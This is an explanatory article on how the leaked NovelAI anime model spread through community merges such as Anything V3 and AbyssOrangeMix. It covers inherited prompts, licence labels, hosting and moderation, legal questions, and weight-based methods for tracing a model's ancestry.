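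*Legacy Parameters for Anime-based Models*, a training guide by justTNP, also treated the leaked model as a standard base. It lists "NovelAI — SD 1.5" with a download link, a mirror and recommended settings. justTNP now keeps these settings as a "time capsule". justTNP's main guide, *Fictional Characters Among Other Things*, gained instructions for Anima, a newer model, in July 2026.

The preference probably reinforced itself. People who trained a LoRA on the leaked model could expect it to work on many popular checkpoints, and people who published another merge from the same family could offer users the existing LoRAs. A model with a different base started without them. According to *Yet Another /hbg/ Training Rentry*, the leak had already made earlier attempts at anime models "irrelevant".

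### Inherited prompts and settings

Users carried over NovelAI's way of prompting along with the weights. *Any(thing) Mix(es)* uses the same settings for all its sample pictures: a prompt that begins with "masterpiece, best quality, 1girl", a CLIP skip of 2, and a negative prompt of 17 items, from "lowres" and "bad anatomy" to "username" and "blurry". The negative prompt probably comes from a preset on NovelAI's website.

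A negative prompt names what the picture should not contain. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once for each prompt, and the program combines the predictions as

*ε* = *ε*₋ + *g* × (*ε*₊ − *ε*₋),

where *ε*₊ belongs to the ordinary prompt, *ε*₋ to the negative one, and *g* is the CFG scale. With *g* above 1, the picture moves away from whatever the negative prompt describes. This works only if the model has learned the words, and several of the 17 items are Danbooru tags.

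Some people didn't think the full set was necessary. Yuno779 recommended CLIP skip 2 for Anything but told users to write a negative prompt for each picture instead of using a fixed one. WarriorMama777 accepted CLIP skip 1 or 2 for AbyssOrangeMix2 and suggested starting with only "worst quality, low quality" as the negative prompt. alea31415 saw no difference between LoRAs trained with the two CLIP skip settings.

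Parts of the prompting routine have outlasted the leaked weights. Anima, a CircleStone Labs anime model with training data up to September 2025, derives from Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2 rather than Stable Diffusion. Its users still write Danbooru tags, which they can mix with ordinary sentences, and the prompt recommended in its model card still begins "masterpiece, best quality". These quality tags affect the base model's output because the developers included them in the training captions. For a version trained without them, the phrase is unnecessary but "safe to leave in", according to the card.

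Anima's recommended negative prompt keeps only four of the 17 items on the old list: "worst quality", "low quality", "blurry" and "jpeg artifacts". Anima doesn't use CLIP skip, because its text encoder is a Qwen language model instead of CLIP. Merges in the Illustrious family, which descends from SDXL, keep more of the list. In *MellowMixSilky ILL*, Noginowa recommends a negative prompt for one of these merges that has seven of the 17 items, including "bad anatomy" and "bad hands".

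### Civitai

Many of these merges and LoRAs spread through Civitai, which opened in late 2022. It had 100,000 registered users by January 2023 and 3 million by November. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) attribute much of its appeal to an interface that showed large sample pictures for every model. One user complained that people on Hugging Face could not see what a model's pictures looked like.

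Civitai had almost no moderation at first. In January 2023, users suggested that it publish a form for copyright takedown requests, and the company's account replied "solid idea". Staff said they had copied their terms of service from standard hosting terms and that none of them were lawyers. Fuller rules in mid-2023 covered sexual violence, child abuse imagery, hate and the depiction of real people. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. These rules cover what a model depicts and don't address whether its weights were stolen. Neither source mentions a Civitai rule against leaked models or merges made from them.

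There also seems to be no count of the models that descend from the leak. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 models that were on Civitai in January 2025. Of these, 9,948 were checkpoints and 221,304 were LoRAs and other add-ons. The tag "anime" appeared on 32% of the models, but it describes the images they produce, so it can't be used to identify which models contain weights from the leak.

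A larger survey of websites, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), has the same limitation. On eight sites, it found 23,947 models that their makers advertised for uses the sites prohibit or restrict, and it grouped them by base family, such as Illustrious, Pony or the early versions of Stable Diffusion. A merge containing animefull would fall in the same early Stable Diffusion group as a merge unrelated to NovelAI.

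## Models whose origin was lost

No website recorded which merges contained the leaked model, so the obvious way to find out was to ask whoever made the merge, but the maker did not always know. One user who wanted to keep leaked weights out of further fine-tuning asked about EimisAnimeDiffusion, an anime model on Hugging Face. Its maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through merging. The maker could not confirm this because they had forgotten which models went into the merge. They planned to use only Waifu Diffusion or other models without leaked weights next time, but were in no hurry because remaking the model would be expensive.

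The weights suggest a closer connection to NovelAI's model than the maker remembered. In the comparison made with JosephusCheung's similarity program, a model listed as "Emis1.0", presumably the first version of EimisAnimeDiffusion, scored 99.9% against NovelAI's model, while Anything V3 scored 98.3%. Emis1.0 scored 83.9% against Stable Diffusion 1.4, almost the same as NovelAI's own model did. The program examines only part of the U-Net, but the leaked model or a near copy probably supplied almost all of that part.

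The maker of another model, "Nothing", started from Anything V3 and wrote on the model card that most of NovelAI's model had been taken out. The card then lists six further ingredients, two of them as question marks, with an apology for not keeping track. It does not explain the removal, but the usual method would be add difference with a minus sign. If *d* is the difference between NovelAI's model and Stable Diffusion, *s* is its share in Anything V3 and *r* is everything else, then subtracting *k* × *d* gives

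Stable Diffusion + (*s* − *k*) × *d* + *r*.

The leaked model disappears completely only if *k* equals *s*, and Yuno779 never published *s*. The unknown ingredients could also have reintroduced some of the leaked model.

Sometimes a model's origin was disclosed, but the information was lost in the next merge. WarriorMama777, who made AbyssOrangeMix2, had openly acknowledged using NovelAI's model in many merges. When a Japanese hobbyist combined AbyssOrangeMix2 with a model called YaguruMagiku, the hobbyist mentioned only a rumour that the leaked NovelAI model was among the models behind them, and advised people who objected to the leak to avoid the merge.

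Poor records are common outside anime models too. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming a base model is optional and unverified (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). The same paper cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. For language models, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) identified 155 patterns of reuse, involving steps such as fine-tuning and merging. Of these patterns, 86 did not appear in uploaders' own declarations.

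### Licence labels

Uploaders on Hugging Face also choose the licence shown on a model's page. LibreSD put Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, on the leaked files. In *ModelBackup*, SurpassHR chose the GPL, a software licence, for a file uploaded with the note "NovelAI Leak". Copies of Anything V3, such as liqira's *anythingv3* and NoCrypt's *Anything-v3-0*, carry different licences depending on who posted them. One version of the *OrangeMixs* card has CC0, which gives up all rights in a work.

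| Uploader or collection | Contents | Licence label | Commercial use under that licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreSD | leaked checkpoints | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | yes, except for a list of forbidden uses |
| SurpassHR | leaked checkpoint | GPL | yes, but modified versions must stay under the GPL |
| liqira | Anything V3 | CC BY 3.0 | yes, with credit |
| NoCrypt | Anything V3 | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | yes, except for a list of forbidden uses |
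| *OrangeMixs* | merges, many containing NovelAI's model | CC0 | yes, without conditions |

The OpenRAIL-M label is at least partly right, because anyone who passes on a model made from Stable Diffusion must include Stable Diffusion's list of forbidden uses. But Stability AI's permission covers only Stability AI's work, and the label does not show that the file also contains a second company's training.

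Later copies repeat the licence label. In 2026, two people converted Anything V5 to run on Android phones. Both started from a version that ModelsLab, which sells access to models, had posted for its own paid service. Mouserat, who made *Anything V5 (MNN)*, described the original as a popular Stable Diffusion 1.5 checkpoint from Civitai and said that the licence permitted commercial use. Mouserat had looked on Hugging Face for an upload by V5's author but found none, took ModelsLab's licence label "at face value", and told commercial users to check the origin themselves. latentdivergence, who made *anything-v5-int8-onnx*, wrote that the licence was inherited from the source model and that its restrictions "travel with the weights".

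Neither page mentions NovelAI or Yuno779. Both converters were fairly careful and documented exactly what the conversion had changed, but their records go back only as far as the page they downloaded from. Hugging Face's automatic family tree also wrongly lists Mouserat's file as a fine-tune, although Mouserat did no training.

### Malware warnings and missing models

Unofficial copies also posed a security risk because older checkpoints use pickle, a Python format that can run instructions on the user's computer when a program opens the file. The news report *Hugging Face*, published by heise online, covers research by the security company ReversingLabs and describes models on the Hugging Face site that gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

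Hugging Face's scanner marked the VAE in NoCrypt's copy of Anything V3 as "suspicious", but not the main checkpoint. This was probably a false alarm. V3's VAE is the leaked file renamed, and it contains a leftover training component that is unusual in a model file. The scanner found five imported components in NoCrypt's VAE, the same number as in LibreSD's copy of the leaked VAE. The virus scan on the page where a1079602570 posted the leaked file found nothing. The warning is therefore better evidence of the VAE's origin than of malware.

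After Anything V4 was deleted, someone at ARC Lab told multimodalart that they had updated the demo's link to the model. Deleting a repository normally removes its description and change history too, so people who use a surviving copy have only the new uploader's account of the model.

### NovelAI's own release

In August 2024, almost two years after the theft, NovelAI itself put V1 on Hugging Face, in the repository *nai-anime-v1-full*. NovelAI calls it "our oldest anime model" and offers the weights for research and personal use. Users must comply with both of the model's licences. OpenRAIL-M applies because the model comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 forbids commercial use, requires credit, and obliges anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence.

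The release probably contains the same model as the leaked animefull files. NovelAI says it trained V1 on its full dataset and that users need CLIP skip 2, and both details fit the leaked model. Checksums cannot confirm the match, because NovelAI posted the U-Net and the VAE as separate files, while each leaked checkpoint combines all the parts. Somebody would have to compare the weights one by one, and no such comparison seems to be public. The comparison would be easy, since deepghs's converted copy of animefull-latest also has a separate U-Net. The leak included three animefull checkpoints, so the official version might match one of them exactly and differ slightly from the others.

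NovelAI left out the text encoder and told users to take it from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which implies NovelAI had never changed it. A merge whose text encoder matches the leaked one could therefore have got it from plain Stable Diffusion, so only the U-Net is useful for tracing the leaked model.

### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts

Anlatan's takedown notices presented the leaked material as copyrighted. That is uncontroversial for the stolen source code, which people wrote, but doubtful for the weights. Under American law, weights are unlikely to qualify because they are generated by a training process rather than a human author, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Anlatan could argue that NovelAI's staff chose the pictures, tags and training settings, and that an original selection or arrangement can be protected. Chambers accepts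 a version of this argument for embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces from its input, but calls the protection "thin" and says it does not cover the individual numbers. Even if the same reasoning applied to weights, it might not help against a merge, which changes nearly all of them.

European law has a similar obstacle. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that a weight is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number, and EU copyright doesn't protect anything dictated by technical function. The article suggests the EU's separate database right as an alternative, since it protects investment instead of originality. This right would probably not help Anlatan, which is American, because it is for makers based in the EU. EU courts also count only the investment in collecting or checking existing data, whereas training creates new numbers.

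Trade secret law fits the theft much better. Nolan and Fitzgerald, in *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs*, note that it protects only against people who obtain a secret by "improper means", which include theft and electronic espionage. The intruder clearly did so. American law can also apply to people who received the secret later if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was stolen. A person who downloaded a file described as a NovelAI leak had reason to know, but someone who installs Anything V5 on a phone from a page that mentions only Stable Diffusion and Civitai has a much better defence. A model may also no longer be secret after thousands of people have downloaded it, and NovelAI gave up any remaining secrecy in V1's U-Net and VAE when it published them.

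NovelAI's terms of service bind only the subscribers who accepted them, not someone who got the model from a torrent or a Baidu folder. NovelAI's 2024 licence is also hard to apply to merges. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, says that share-alike terms traditionally cover direct adaptations of creative works, and that their effect on models trained on such works depends on the facts of each case. A merge is closer to a direct adaptation than a newly trained model is, because a program calculates it from the original weights. But if copyright doesn't protect those weights, the licence's share-alike condition may not apply.

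The official release therefore does little for older merges labelled as open to commercial use. If NovelAI has rights in the weights, the makers of those merges had no authority to permit commercial use, and the 2024 licence still forbids selling access to the result. At most, it might cover private use of an old merge, or sharing that meets both licences. If NovelAI has no such rights, people may not need permission from either NovelAI or the merge makers. On the model card for ACertainThing, JosephusCheung permits redistribution and commercial use, but that does not establish what users may do with any NovelAI weights the model may contain.

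### Takedowns and accusations

Anlatan did send takedown notices, but mostly about the leaked files themselves. In addition to the complaints to Google and GitHub, NovelAI sent Hugging Face a notice dated 22 November 2022, which is listed in the site's public log, *takedown-notices*. The notice did not clear the site of copies. SurpassHR's file was still there about two years after its upload, with "NovelAI Leak" next to its name.

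In the hostile thread about Anything V3, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, someone told the uploader that Anlatan had not sent them a notice and that they should not trust "random throwaway accounts". An anonymous user called crackedNovelailLEAKmodel, who had no other visible activity on Hugging Face, posted a similar accusation on the page for xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0*. In the post's title, the user alleged that V4 contains animefull-final-pruned, that commercial use is forbidden, and that the model breaks copyright, trademark and unfair competition law as well as its own licence. V4 is a difficult case because its maker did not create the earlier versions. Anlatan does not appear to have sued anyone over the leaked model or a merge made from it.

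### Testing a model's ancestry

Without reliable labels, the remaining evidence of a model's origin is in its weights. Checksums can identify only exact copies, such as the leaked VAE that Gavin123 posted in *Upload Anything-V3.0.vae.pt*. Merging in even 1% of another model changes a checkpoint's checksum completely. Some hobbyist tools used a weaker fingerprint, including JosephusCheung's program, which labelled each file with eight characters calculated from only 64 kilobytes of it. Two checkpoints that differed elsewhere could therefore get the same label.

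The program's similarity score also works for models that are not identical, but it averages only eight of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers. In January 2023, Bing-su (2023) repackaged the program as *sdsim*, with instructions that include a comparison of ACertainModel and AbyssOrangeMix2 against animefull-latest.

The scores are hard to interpret. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a continuation of version 1.2, but the two scored 71.5% against each other, lower than the 83.8% between 1.4 and NovelAI's model, so a low score does not prove that models are unrelated. ACertainThing scored 89.9% against NovelAI's model, which could mean that it contains a modest share of the leaked weights or that it was trained in a similar way.

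The Civitai article *An attempt at classification of models (SD v.1.5)* (2023) tried to improve the method. Its author compared 100 popular models with 18 reference models, including NovelAI's, and found that averaging the layer scores gave strange groupings because very different sets of scores could have the same average. The author instead kept all 16 layer scores for each comparison, giving 288 numbers per model, and grouped models whose numbers rose and fell together, hoping to recognise an ingredient even after further merging had diluted it. Many anime models fell into one large cluster. The author cautioned that this did not prove direct descent, and models trained on similar pictures might well end up in the same cluster.

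A better test first removes what all these models have in common. Let *S* be Stable Diffusion 1.4, *N* NovelAI's model and *M* the model in question. The test subtracts *S* from both and measures the angle between the remaining changes:

cos *θ* = (*M* − *S*) · (*N* − *S*) / (|*M* − *S*| × |*N* − *S*|)

A value of 1 means that the changes point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Suppose *M* mixes NovelAI's model with one unrelated fine-tune whose changes are equally large. A 50% share of NovelAI's model gives a cosine of 0.71, a 25% share gives 0.32, and a 10% share gives 0.11. For two random directions among 860 million weights, the cosine is typically around 0.00003, so even 0.11 would stand out. But the changes in real anime models are not random, so the tester also needs scores for anime models known to be free of the leaked weights, to see how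 much similarity comes from training on the same kind of pictures. NovelAI's official U-Net now provides a legitimate copy of *N* for such research.

The cosine does not measure how much of the leaked model is present. A mixture of 10% NovelAI and 90% plain Stable Diffusion scores 1, because its only change is a smaller version of NovelAI's. To estimate shares, Bin Adil and Aamir look for the numbers *β*ᵢ that come closest to satisfying

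*M* − *S* ≈ Σ *β*ᵢ (*P*ᵢ − *S*),

where the *P*ᵢ are possible parents. The base model gets whatever share is left, so that the total is 1. Their program reads only samples from the same positions in each model, 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. This works because merging applies the same formula to the sampled weights as to all the others.

They tested it on language models with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, a merge with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The program classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, since an unrelated second parent can remove about 25% by chance. In a separate test of 15 models, it identified the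 correct parent for all 13 it scored and produced no false positives in 107 difficult comparisons.

### When the tests fail

The calculation depends on a good list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the program assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, although the model had not been merged from it directly. Anime merges would often have this problem. A test of nutmeg-mix that included both Anything V3 and animefull might not be able to separate their shares, since V3's changes probably point in much the same direction as animefull's. Leaving V3 out could give a reasonable estimate of the leaked model's total share, but would not show whether that share came directly or through V3.

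Similarity also can't show which of two models came from the other, because *M* is as similar to *N* as *N* is to *M*. *Witness Overlap* (2026) therefore separates finding a family of models from working out which models descend from which, and starts the second task from a known base model. An older method, Neural Lineage, needs the fine-tuning data, which *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) calls impractical because dishonest publishers are unlikely to disclose it. For the NovelAI leak, dates often show which model came first.

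Merging alone does not usually hide a parent model. When *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared a Japanese language model with the three models merged into it, most methods found substantial similarity to all three. A parent is harder to detect after extensive later training or if its share of the merge is very small, and someone trying to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing what it does. Deliberate subtraction, as in "Nothing", could also bring the measured share close to zero in a model that descended from the leak.

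No test of weights can detect a link between two models if one learned only from the other's pictures. For example, if some of the training pictures for Yuno779's V3.2++ came from NovelAI's model or a merge containing it, V3.2++ could have learned the NovelAI model's style from them without inheriting any of its weights.
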